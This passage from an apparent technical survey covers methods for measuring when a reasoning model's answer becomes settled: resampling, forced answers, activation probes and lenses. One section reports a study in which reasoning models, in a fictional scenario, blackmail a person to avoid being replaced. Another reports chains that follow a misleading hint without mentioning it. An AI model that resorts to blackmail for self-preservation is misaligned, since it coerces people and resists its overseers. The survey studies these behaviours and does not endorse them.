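| 50 | 0.065 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 3% |
| 128 | 0.041 | 2% |

If 14 of 20 continuations (70%) reach a given answer, the true probability of reaching it could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

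Unanimous results are also uncertain. If each continuation has a probability $d$ of ending in a different answer, the chance that none of 20 does so is $(1-d)^{20}$, which falls to 5% when $d$ is about 14%. The common rule of thumb $3/N$, where $N$ is the number of continuations, puts this value of $d$ at 15%. Twenty matching answers are therefore too few to show even 90% stability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% stability takes about 59 matching answers.

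Comparing two neighbouring cuts is harder still, because both estimates contain sampling error. Suppose the true stability stays at 70% across a chain of 144 sentences, and the researcher runs 100 continuations from each sentence. The difference between neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so about seven pairs of estimates will differ by more than 13 points by chance.

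In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the movement in real curves comes from sampling noise. For two questions, they sampled 1,000 continuations at every token, divided them into separate subsets and compared the subsets' answer distributions. On logarithmic axes, the differences between subsets shrank with sample size at a slope of −0.49, close to the −0.5 expected from sampling noise alone. With enough continuations, the curves became smooth except for sudden changes at a few tokens. Most small jumps in a curve based on few continuations are therefore noise.

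### The most that any reader can predict

The true $R_t$ limits how well any reader of the prefix can predict the final answer, and the limit has a short derivation. Let $A$ be the final answer the model will give after a prefix $x$, and let $g(x)$ be a reader's guess. The answer depends on $x$ and on random draws that have not happened yet. At this prefix, the reader is right with probability

$$P(A = g(x) \mid x) = R_x(g(x)) \le \max_a R_x(a)$$

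Averaging over all prefixes in a test gives

$$\text{expected accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\max_a R_x(a)\bigr]$$

A guess based on the activations is still a function of $x$, so the same limit applies. Guessing at random does not help either, because the reader's random choices are independent of the model's later ones.

If 14 of 20 continuations end in B, the estimated ceiling on a probe's accuracy at that prefix is 70%. A probe that is right 70% of the time at such prefixes captures all the available information about which answer will come. For a probe that outputs probabilities, the best possible output is $R_x$.

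The estimated ceiling tends to be too high when several answers are close, because the researcher uses the share of whichever answer came out ahead. If two answers are equally likely, the larger share among 20 continuations averages 59%, not 50%. One remedy is to use half the continuations to choose the leading answer and the other half to measure its share. On average, this second estimate is, if anything, too low, so the two estimates bracket the true value.

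A probe can beat the ceiling by luck in a small test. On 100 prefixes with a true ceiling of 70%, a perfect probe would score 79% or more about 3% of the time. A probe that stays above the true ceiling in large tests must be getting information about the outcome from outside the prefix, which researchers call leakage. It may have received activations from tokens after the cut, or it may have been trained on other prefixes from the same run and learned to link features of that run to its answer.

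The selection of test cases can also produce a score above the ceiling. If a study keeps only runs that ended correctly, a reader who solves the question will score 100%, even where only 70% of continuations reach the correct answer. The ceiling also applies only if the original run and the continuations used the same sampling settings. If the original run always took the most probable token, the prefix fully determined its answer and the ceiling is 100%.

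### Answers that turn on one token

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* introduced token-level outcome curves in 2024. The study had GPT-3.5 write one response by always choosing the most probable token. At each position, the study then substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations after each. A second model extracted the final answers.

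Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of answers after the model writes token $w$ at position $t$. The outcome distribution at that position is

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. This is the resampled distribution, with the known probabilities of the next token as weights. It also shows which alternative token leads to which answer.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations gave her as the answer. Another name was also likely at that token, but the rest of the response followed from the one the model picked. Less meaningful tokens could have the same effect. In one mathematics problem, the most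 likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

The study ran a statistical test for sudden changes in each curve, using about 30 questions per task. The test found at least one change in 63% of responses when the task was to join the last letters of names, in 27–43% of responses to the mathematics and question-answering tasks, and in none when the task was simply to track coin flips. When the test found no change, the model had usually favoured a single answer throughout.

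The share of continuations that reach the correct answer changes more on longer problems. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* divides chains on AIME 2024 problems into 20 chunks and tracks this share. It covers six models and includes only chains that ended correctly, on questions the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, a single chunk raised the share by more than 40 percentage points in 36–62% of chains, and the share fell by at least 30 points at some stage in 5–41%. These changes are much larger than the sampling error with 128 continuations.

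The paper also reports that only 15–45% of the curves rose without a setback, which it defines as a drop of more than 10 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. Sampling error matters much more here. If the true share stayed at 50%, the difference between neighbouring estimates would have a standard error of 6.25 percentage points, and a curve of 20 estimates would show at least one such drop about two-thirds of the time. If the share stayed at 10%, this would happen less than a tenth of the time. So some of the reported setbacks are probably noise.

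In some chains, continuations rarely reached the eventual answer until the end. For 20% of the correct chains from Qwen2.5-1.5B, fewer than 5% of continuations from the second-to-last cut were correct. This happened in 0% of the correct chains from the much larger Qwen3-32B. The paper attributes these late rises to lucky guesses. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B gave the correct answer, 80, after a long passage that did not lead to it, and wrote that it was guessing.

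### Why resampling and forced answering disagree

Unlike forced answering, resampling lets the model finish thinking before it answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. After every sentence in these chains, they forced 100 answers and separately sampled 100 continuations.

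In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. Counting four digits for every 6 gives 20, which the model first pursued. The share of continuations that reached 19 declined between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model started converting the number to decimal.

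Forced answers did not reveal this turning point. At sentence 13, the model had chosen a method that would lead to 19 but had not yet done the calculation. Twenty sentences later, it had the decimal value, 419,430, and used it to work out the number of binary digits. Choosing the method made the final answer far more predictable well before the model could give that answer when forced to.

The forced-answer curve can also be high for an answer that is not settled. A model that has just reached a plausible but wrong result may give it confidently when forced to answer, yet correct it in most continuations.

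To compare sentences, the team measures how much each one changes the distribution of final answers. The model often writes much the same sentence again when it resamples, so they count only continuations in which the replacement has a different meaning. The importance of sentence $r_i$ is

$$I(r_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[P(A \mid \text{a different sentence}) \,\|\, P(A \mid r_i)\bigr]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

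Sentences that carry out calculations caused the largest shifts with forced answers, but sentences that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step mattered more with resampling. This suggests that the model's choice of method often determines its answer, and that the calculations mostly follow from that choice. The study used only 20 chains, on problems picked because their outcomes varied, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens on easy questions.

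### Content that returns after removal

If a model can reach an idea by several routes, removing one sentence that states it may have little effect because the idea comes back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling whenever the removed content reappeared. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep its content out.

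They applied this to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Starting from 20 chains per model that ended in blackmail, they sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four interventions, and their absence had almost no effect on the decision, so a reason that appears before a decision need not have contributed to it. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

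The team also compared ways of changing the prefix by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. They wrote these sentences by hand, took them from other chains or sampled them from the model at that point. The sampled sentences reduced blackmail much more than the others, in some cases to zero. The immediate effects differed less, with the model changing its plan straight afterwards in 65% of cases for handwritten sentences and 67% for sampled ones. Text that the model would not have written itself may therefore change its next few sentences without having a lasting effect. This is a reason for caution about tests that alter a chain by hand, including the experiments with inserted mistakes and changed numbers described earlier.

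Another experiment shows an answer gradually becoming more likely. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first $i$ sentences of that chain into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations.

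As Macar and colleagues moved more of the chain, the model gave the hinted answer more often, usually with no sharp jump at any sentence. They conclude that the hint biases many small decisions along the way. For example, hinted chains contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests less backtracking.

Part of the rise could come from selection, because every chain in the sample ended in the hinted answer. It would be useful to compare these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If both sets of curves rose in the same way, the gradual rise would be better evidence of how the model reaches wrong answers in general than of how hints affect it. The curves also measure what the model does without the hint. With the original prompt, which includes the hint, the answer might have been stable from the start.

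### Whether wrong answers are less stable

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* includes stability curves for two Qwen2.5 models on AIME problems in which wrong answers are as stable as correct ones, sometimes from early in the reasoning. These are individual examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

In a broader comparison, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*) cut each response after 75% of its tokens, sampled one continuation and checked whether it reached the original answer. One continuation is very weak evidence about a single chain, but the average over thousands of chains is informative. The table shows how often two of their five models repeated an answer, averaged over problems where the model gave at least one correct and one wrong answer.

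| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, correct / wrong | Nemotron2-9B, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66% / 22% | 45% / 38% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 88% / 48% | 79% / 50% |
| AIME 2025 | 96% / 62% | 70% / 43% |
| Brumo 2025 | 84% / 57% | 81% / 55% |

Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Iwase and colleagues use this to improve majority voting, in which a system samples many answers and returns the most common one. Giving more weight to answers that reappear matched the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off, using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. But GPT-OSS-120B repeated its wrong answers on AIME 62% of the time, so an answer that reappears is not necessarily correct.

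The gap could appear even if correct reasoning did not commit a model more firmly. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. If its continuations ignored the prefix, it would still repeat a correct answer 60% of the time and any given wrong answer only 10% of the time. To measure what the prefix contributes, a researcher has to compare $R_t(a^*)$ with $R_0(a^*)$, the share of runs that reach the same answer from the question alone.

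The prefix seems to contribute something. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, GPT-OSS-120B is right about 34% of the time on a first attempt but repeats correct answers 66% of the time. The two averages cover somewhat different sets of problems, so the comparison is approximate.

### Comparing a prefix with a fresh start

A rising curve can also result from the token budget. If every continuation gets the same number of tokens, those that start later have less work left. More of them will therefore finish, even if the model could easily reproduce the earlier reasoning.

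In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested this explanation with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 mathematics problems. For each of the 178 pairs of model and problem, Bulut cut one chain of thought at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and sampled four continuations from each cut, with up to 1,024 tokens of further reasoning. The models also started again from the question alone, with budgets from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

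Let $P(t, B)$ be the share of correct continuations after $t$ tokens of the original chain and up to $B$ new ones, and let $Q(C)$ be the share of correct fresh attempts with a budget of $C$ tokens. The advantage of the prefix is

$$\text{adv}(t) = P(t, B) - Q(t + B)$$

so both sides have the same total number of tokens. Bulut looked for cells where at least 75% of continuations were correct, the advantage was at least 50 percentage points, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens still fell short of 75%. Only 1 of the 178 cells met these conditions. In some of the others, the model had seemed to make a breakthrough partway through its chain. But when Bulut raised the continuation budget to 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the chain.

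The figure of 1 in 178 overstates how rare such prefixes are. In 84 cells the model did not solve the problem by the study's criteria, and in 43 it succeeded almost from the start. That leaves 51 cells where the effect could easily have appeared. The estimates are also rough, because a success rate estimated from four attempts has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. Bulut notes that a true success rate of 50% produces at least three successes in four attempts 31% of the time. He collected more attempts in doubtful cases.

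The prefixes were still useful. In nine cells with long prefixes and exactly matched total tokens, continuing always beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. But in 11 of the 13 long-prefix cells examined, a fresh attempt with the largest budget also reached 75%. In these models, earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and seldom led to an answer that a fresh attempt couldn't reach.

Bulut measured correctness rather than stability, so a prefix that commits a model to a wrong answer would not count as valuable in his study, even though it might largely determine the outcome. His results also show that success rates from the same starting point can depend heavily on the token budget. On problems that were not solved almost immediately, the share that Ministral-3 solved from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, while Gemma-4's share stayed at 10–12%.

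A study of stability should report its token limit and use the same limit for the prefix and continuation combined at every cut. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* does this by subtracting the length of the prefix from a limit of about 32,000 tokens and giving the continuation the remainder.

### Temperature and cost

The temperature controls how random the sampling is. If the model gives token $w$ a score $z_w$, its probability at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{z_w/T}$, so a lower temperature shifts probability towards the highest-scoring tokens. Bogdan and colleagues use 0.6, Macar and colleagues 0.7 and Bigelow and colleagues 1.0.

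These differences can change whether an answer looks settled. Suppose only the next token affects the answer, and at a temperature of 1.0 the model chooses the usual token 95% of the time and an alternative 5% of the time. At 0.6, the alternative falls to about 0.7%. Many studies also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 95%. That limit would remove the alternative altogether, raising the estimated stability from 95% to 100% without any change in the model or the prefix. Stability figures from studies with different settings are therefore not directly comparable.

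Resampling is also expensive. With $K$ evenly spaced cuts in a chain of $T$ tokens and $N$ continuations from each, the model has to generate about

$$\frac{N K T}{2}$$

tokens, because an average continuation covers half the chain. The chains in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens per chain. *Forking Paths* needed about a million per response, at a cost of roughly $2, for much shorter texts.

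Bigelow and colleagues reduce the number of continuations needed by sharing information between neighbouring cuts. Their method looks for sudden changes in the curve, then averages nearby results within each stretch between changes. For a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, five continuations per sentence with this smoothing were about as accurate as 25 without it. At 100 continuations, smoothing gave almost no gain. At the largest jumps, it was slightly worse than the raw data, and its 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time on the questions the team used to develop the method.

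Testing fewer cuts also saves tokens but can miss the point where the answer changes. Sampling every 16 tokens instead of every four more than doubled the error near sudden changes. A researcher could use forced answers to choose where to resample, but in the base-16 problem this would have missed sentence 13.

A few continuations from each chain can be enough when only an average over many chains matters. In a study of how a model evaluates job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, sampled a single continuation from each sentence, and averaged over sentences with similar content. Such an average cannot show whether the answer was settled in a particular chain. Finding that out requires either many continuations from that chain or a way to predict their outcome with less compute, such as a probe trained on the model's activations.

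## Reading the answer from the model's activations

A trained probe can estimate the final answer at every token of a chain without generating any text. Most of the compute goes into training the probe, which requires thousands of finished chains.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Boppana and colleagues trained probes for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of MMLU with four options per question, and 5,280 remained after the team removed those with known errors. The procedure has five steps:

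1. Let the model reason and answer each question, and record the option it chooses.
2. Store the model's activations at every token and every layer.
3. Set some of the questions aside for testing.
4. Cut each training chain at a random point, give the probe the activations up to the cut, and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the option that the model went on to choose.
5. Train a separate probe for each layer, and test each one at every position in the chains for the unseen questions.

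The labels are the model's own choices, correct or not, so the probe learns to predict $a^*$. The random cut points matter because a complete chain usually states its answer near the end. A probe trained only on complete chains could learn to rely on that statement and then predict poorly from short prefixes, which usually lack it.

All prefixes of one chain share a label, so the data has to be split by question to prevent leakage between the training and test sets.

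The layer also matters. In DeepSeek-R1, probes could read the answer at layers from about 20 to 60, and the best result on MMLU came from layer 32. The team seems to have chosen both the layer and the training settings by their accuracy on the test questions. This would inflate the reported accuracy, though with 528 test questions probably by a few percentage points at most.

The training settings made a much larger difference. With the same DeepSeek-R1 activations, the best layer's accuracy ranged from 25.5% to 88%, depending mainly on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the probe's weights. The lowest result is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so a probe that fails may just be badly trained.

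### Reading one token or the whole prefix

Let $h_i$ be the activation vector at token $i$ in the chosen layer. A linear probe that reads only the latest token computes

$$D_t = \text{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

where $W$ has one row of learned weights for each answer option, $b$ is a learned constant for each option, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

An attention probe reads every token in the prefix. It learns an additional vector $q$, which determines how much weight each token receives. In the form that Sarfati and colleagues write out for their forecasting model,

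$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad D_t = \text{softmax}\Bigl(W \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i h_i + b\Bigr)$$

The scores inside the softmax equal $\sum_i \alpha_i W h_i + b$, which is the average of the scores a linear probe would give each token, weighted by $\alpha_i$.

Suppose only one token in a prefix of 1,000 carries a clear sign of the answer. A plain average would give that token a weight of 0.1%. If $q \cdot h_i$ is 7 higher for that token than for the others, its softmax weight is $e^7/(e^7 + 999)$, or about 52%.

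*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that these weights don't have to be recomputed from scratch as the text grows. We can store running totals of $e^{q \cdot h_i}$ and $e^{q \cdot h_i} W h_i$ and add each new token's contribution.

Boppana and colleagues' best attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, and their best linear probe reached 31.85%. Both figures are averages over all positions in each chain and then over questions. The linear probe did slightly better than chance only in the later layers and towards the very end of the chain.

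According to the team, the model stores information about the answer at particular tokens and doesn't repeat it at every later one. It doesn't have to, because its attention can retrieve the information from those earlier tokens when it writes the answer. A linear probe applied to a token in the middle of a sentence about something else therefore finds little, while an attention probe can also read the earlier tokens.

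The comparison has two weaknesses. The team tuned the training settings on the attention probe and reused them for the linear probe, so settings tuned for the linear probe might narrow the gap. The linear probe also had to use the same weights at every position in free-form text. The arithmetic results below show that linear probes can read single tokens almost perfectly when each probe handles only one position.

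To check that the attention probe was not solving the questions itself, the team trained another probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, close to chance. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe capable of a lot of computation would fail this test. The result shows that the test questions do not leak their answers, but not how much of the solving the original probe does itself.

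### Easy questions, hard questions and model size

On MMLU, the probes for both models predicted the final answer well above chance from the first step of the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, where the questions usually take several steps to answer, their accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong in 40% of cases. Averaged over the whole chain, the probes' accuracy was 67.77% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS.

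The probes were trained only on MMLU, so part of the drop could come from the change of dataset. Training them further on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference, but so few questions were unlikely to correct a mismatch. Forced answering is better evidence against this explanation, because it needs no training and showed the same gradual rise.

The team then trained probes on smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output.

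| Model | Best probe's average accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
| 32 billion | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 88% |

All the probes approached perfect accuracy by the end of the chain, but their accuracy differed earlier on. The probe for the smallest model started near chance, and its accuracy rose steeply only in the second half. Boppana and colleagues conclude that larger models can recall more answers directly, while smaller ones have to work them out in writing.

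The same pattern could appear if the small models would reach different answers on different runs from the same early prefix, because no method could then predict their answers accurately from that prefix. The probe's low accuracy would mean that the answer was still undecided, rather than decided but hard to read from the activations. Resampling the small models' chains from early prefixes would distinguish the two cases. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed at many layers, which the team suspects was due to a problem with training.

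### What a probe's confidence means

The DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both MMLU and GPQA, meaning their probabilities matched how often they were right. The GPT-OSS probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA.

Calibration measures only whether a probe's readings are right on average. Suppose half the prefixes in a test set have a stability of 99% and the other half 81%. A probe that gives 90% to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the settled answers from the less settled ones. A calibrated reading of 90% is therefore an average over the prefixes that receive it, and the true $R_t$ at any one of them may differ.

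A high probe reading held steady in one of the team's examples and changed in another. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% as soon as the question ended. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading barely moved. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for option B after the model had discussed each option. At step 38, the model noted that the question specified Python 3, which has different syntax from Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to option C.

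### Whether "wait" marks a change of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". These phrases would probably be a habit of style if they appeared just as often when the probe showed no uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark every "inflection point", a step where the reasoning backtracked, reached a sudden realisation or reconsidered something.

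They counted a chain as highly confident if the probe gave the eventual answer at least 90% probability from the start of the reasoning to the end. On MMLU, 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 124 of 514 from GPT-OSS met this criterion.

| Model | Inflections per step, highly confident chains | Inflections per step, other chains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.053 | 0.096 |

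In a DeepSeek-R1 chain of 100 steps, these rates give two inflections if the probe is confident throughout and four or five otherwise. The team concludes that inflections mostly express real uncertainty. But the confident chains still contain inflections at almost half the usual rate, so the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's reading is too strong.

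Some of the difference also comes from how the groups are defined. A chain cannot count as highly confident if the probe's leading answer changes, so all real changes of answer fall into the other group. Harder questions might also both lower the probe's confidence and lead to more phrases of doubt in the text, without any direct link between the two.

If inflections in the text are directly linked to changes in the activations, the two should occur close together. The team looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option from one step to the next, and checked whether an inflection followed within ten steps. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of jumps, compared with 35% of stretches that began without one. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as frequent after a jump. On GPQA, the pattern disappeared for DeepSeek-R1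 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The trends also changed considerably with other window lengths and jump sizes, so these data don't establish whether the written doubt comes before or after the change in the activations.

### When the answer appears only at the last step

MMLU and GPQA mix factual recall with reasoning, so it is hard to tell why an answer became decodable when it did. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including some that are almost impossible to answer without working through a series of steps.

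Their reader, Tele-Lens, takes the activation vector $h$ of a single token and computes

$$\tilde{h} = \text{GeLU}(hA)B, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(\tilde{h}L)$$

The matrix $A$ reduces $h$ to 256 numbers, GeLU applies a smooth curve to each one, and $B$ expands the result back to the original length. The curve lets Tele-Lens detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. $L$ is the model's own matrix for turning its top-layer vectors into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The team trains $A$ and $B$ for each layer and leaves $L$ unchanged.

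They used 12 tasks in three groups. Parity, Cycle and Subsum require explicit step-by-step procedures. Five sets of mathematics and logic problems also need several steps, but less obviously. The last four, including MMLU and the commonsense questions in CSQA, mostly test knowledge and reading. In every task, a single token identifies the answer. The chains came from Qwen3-32B and from a smaller model that the team had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning to make it reason more directly.

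In Parity, the model has to say whether a given digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a sequence of up to 100 digits. For example, it might have to count the 2s in 5 2 2 8 2.

| Digit just counted | 2s so far | Even or odd so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | even |
| 2 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 2 | even |
| 8 | 2 | even |
| 2 | 3 | odd |

After four of the five digits, the running result is "even", but the answer is "odd". Let $f$ be the chance that any remaining digit is a 2, and $k$ the number of digits still to count. The running result matches the final one with probability

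$$\frac{1 + (1-2f)^k}{2}$$

If half the digits are 2s, the running result matches the answer 50% of the time even with one digit left, so it gives no information about the answer. The team's printed example has eighteen 2s among 41 digits. At that rate, the running result one digit before the end would match the answer 56% of the time.

The Tele-Lens results follow this pattern. The table shows the average probability Tele-Lens assigned to the final answer just after the model had counted each of the last digits.

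| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the tasks | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

The answer could in principle be read earlier, because the question contains every digit. For that, the model would have to finish the whole count within its fixed number of layers, which are too few for a long series of dependent steps. It could instead count all the digits in parallel, but these models apparently do not do this reliably. When the team made them answer without reasoning, they scored close to chance on Parity and Cycle.

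The results on the Cycle task are similar. The model receives a list of links between points and must determine whether a path leads from one point to another. Tele-Lens could decode the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

The outcome can be almost certain even when the probe reads near chance. If a model counts reliably, almost every continuation from the bare question ends in the same answer, so $R_0(a^*)$ is close to 1 while the probe is still at 50%. Parity is a real instance of the pocket calculator case in the ferry example.

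It is also an extreme case, because partial progress reveals so little about the answer. A nearly complete sum, by contrast, narrows down the total, so a probe's accuracy could rise gradually even if the model did all the work in writing. Both gradual and sudden rises in accuracy can therefore come from reasoning that the model needs.

On CSQA and MMLU, Tele-Lens found a signal of the final answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning, as Boppana and colleagues did on MMLU. Xu and colleagues regard this signal as a vague impression of the answer, not the result of a plan, because Tele-Lens's predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning. But Tele-Lens reads one vector from one layer, while a model answering without reasoning can use every token of the question at every layer. We should expect Tele-Lens to do worse even if the activations contain a precise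 answer.

The team also looked for signs that the model plans anything besides its answer. In the small model, Tele-Lens had the correct token among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and its accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead. Its predictions of the total length of the reasoning were unreliable on most tasks. They worked on Parity and Subsum, but input length largely determines reasoning length on those tasks, so Tele-Lens could succeed without detecting any plan.

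### Following intermediate results through an arithmetic problem

Parity has only one hidden quantity. In an arithmetic problem with several variables, a researcher can check when each intermediate result appears. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems of five types, such as

$$A = 1 + B,\quad B = 2 + C,\quad C = 1 + 2;\quad A = ?$$

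After three worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a fixed series of equations that gives $C = 3$, then $B = 5$, then $A = 6$. Problems of the same type differ only in their numbers, variable names and signs.

This regularity let the team train a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted a variable as decodable from the first position where the best layer's probe was more than 90% accurate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on problems like the one above.

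| Variable | Calculations needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it | Becomes decodable in the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | $C = 3$ |
| $B$ | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | $B = 5$ |
| $A$ | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | $A = 6$ |

Each value became readable only in the equation that states it, usually a few tokens before the digit. All nine models tested on a simpler type of problem showed this pattern. In most of them, the probes' best accuracy on the final answer before the reasoning was about 17.8%. Such a uniform figure suggests the probes had learned only to guess the most common value.

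For variables that the answer did not depend on, the probes' accuracy never exceeded 44%, so the model seems not to have fully computed them. When Llama-3.2-3B made a mistake, the probes had often read the correct value at an earlier step.

The 50% accuracy for $C$ before the reasoning could mean that the model had started on the sum, or that the probe was doing some of the addition. Suppose the activations represent two numbers $x$ and $y$ by their size. A linear probe can give each possible result $c$ the score

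$$2c(x + y) - c^2 = (x+y)^2 - (x + y - c)^2$$

which is highest when $c = x + y$. The left-hand side is linear in $x$ and $y$, so the probe can add two numbers that the model has merely read. Subtractions, which were also in the data, would need different weights. Even a linear probe can therefore do a single calculation itself, so high accuracy for a value one operation away from the question is weak evidence that the model has computed it.

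If the same expression appears in both the training and test sets, a probe could memorise that $2 + 3$ goes with 5 and seem to read a result that the model had not computed. Kudo and colleagues therefore split the data by expression, so that one such as $1 + 2$ never occurs in both sets. Splitting by question would not prevent the problem, since two different questions can contain the same expression.

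### Reading answers without training a probe

A lens is a reader that uses the model's own output machinery in place of weights trained on labelled answers. It therefore cannot memorise a link between questions and answers in a training set. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a vector from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it came from the top one. If $u_w$ is the vector that the model uses to score word $w$ at its output, the logit lens score is

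$$s(w) = u_w \cdot \text{norm}(h)$$

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its output.

Intermediate layers may not represent a word the way the top layer does. The newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The matrix describes how a small change to a vector in that layer changes the output, averaged over many texts. The J-lens multiplies $h$ by $J_\ell$ before scoring the words.

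*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the J-lens typically had the state among its top five words from layer 7, and the logit lens only from layer 22. The logit lens mainly shows what the model is about to write next, while the J-lens can also show information that later tokens will use.

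The team then checked whether answers were readable before the model began reasoning. They asked it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 questions it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began.

| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable with the logit lens | Readable with the J-lens |
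|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% |
| Combining two facts | 44 | 39% | 43% |
| Deduction and tracking changes | 73 | 53% | 63% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% |

One question asked for the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25, before the model had written "Australia".

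Searching every layer of every token gives a lens many chances to find the answer by chance, so the team ran the same search for a plausible wrong answer to each question. The wrong answer came first in at most 5% of cases for the first three types, so chance explains little of the result there. For the ordering puzzles, the wrong answer came first in 16–20% of cases, more often than the right one.

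The deduction questions also need several steps, yet more than half of their answers could be read in advance. The model may have enough layers to work through a short series of steps internally, but not to count 100 digits. The samples are small. The 43% for combining two facts comes from 44 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 58%. Zahedi and colleagues also did not test whether changing these early activations changes the final answer.

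If a lens fails to find information, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In a test on common words with several meanings, the J-lens at layer 4 ranked the words only about 200th at the tokens where they appeared. It did much better on names. A lens finds only information in a form that resembles a word, whereas a trained probe can learn whatever form the information takes in a particular layer.

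### Predicting a distribution of answers

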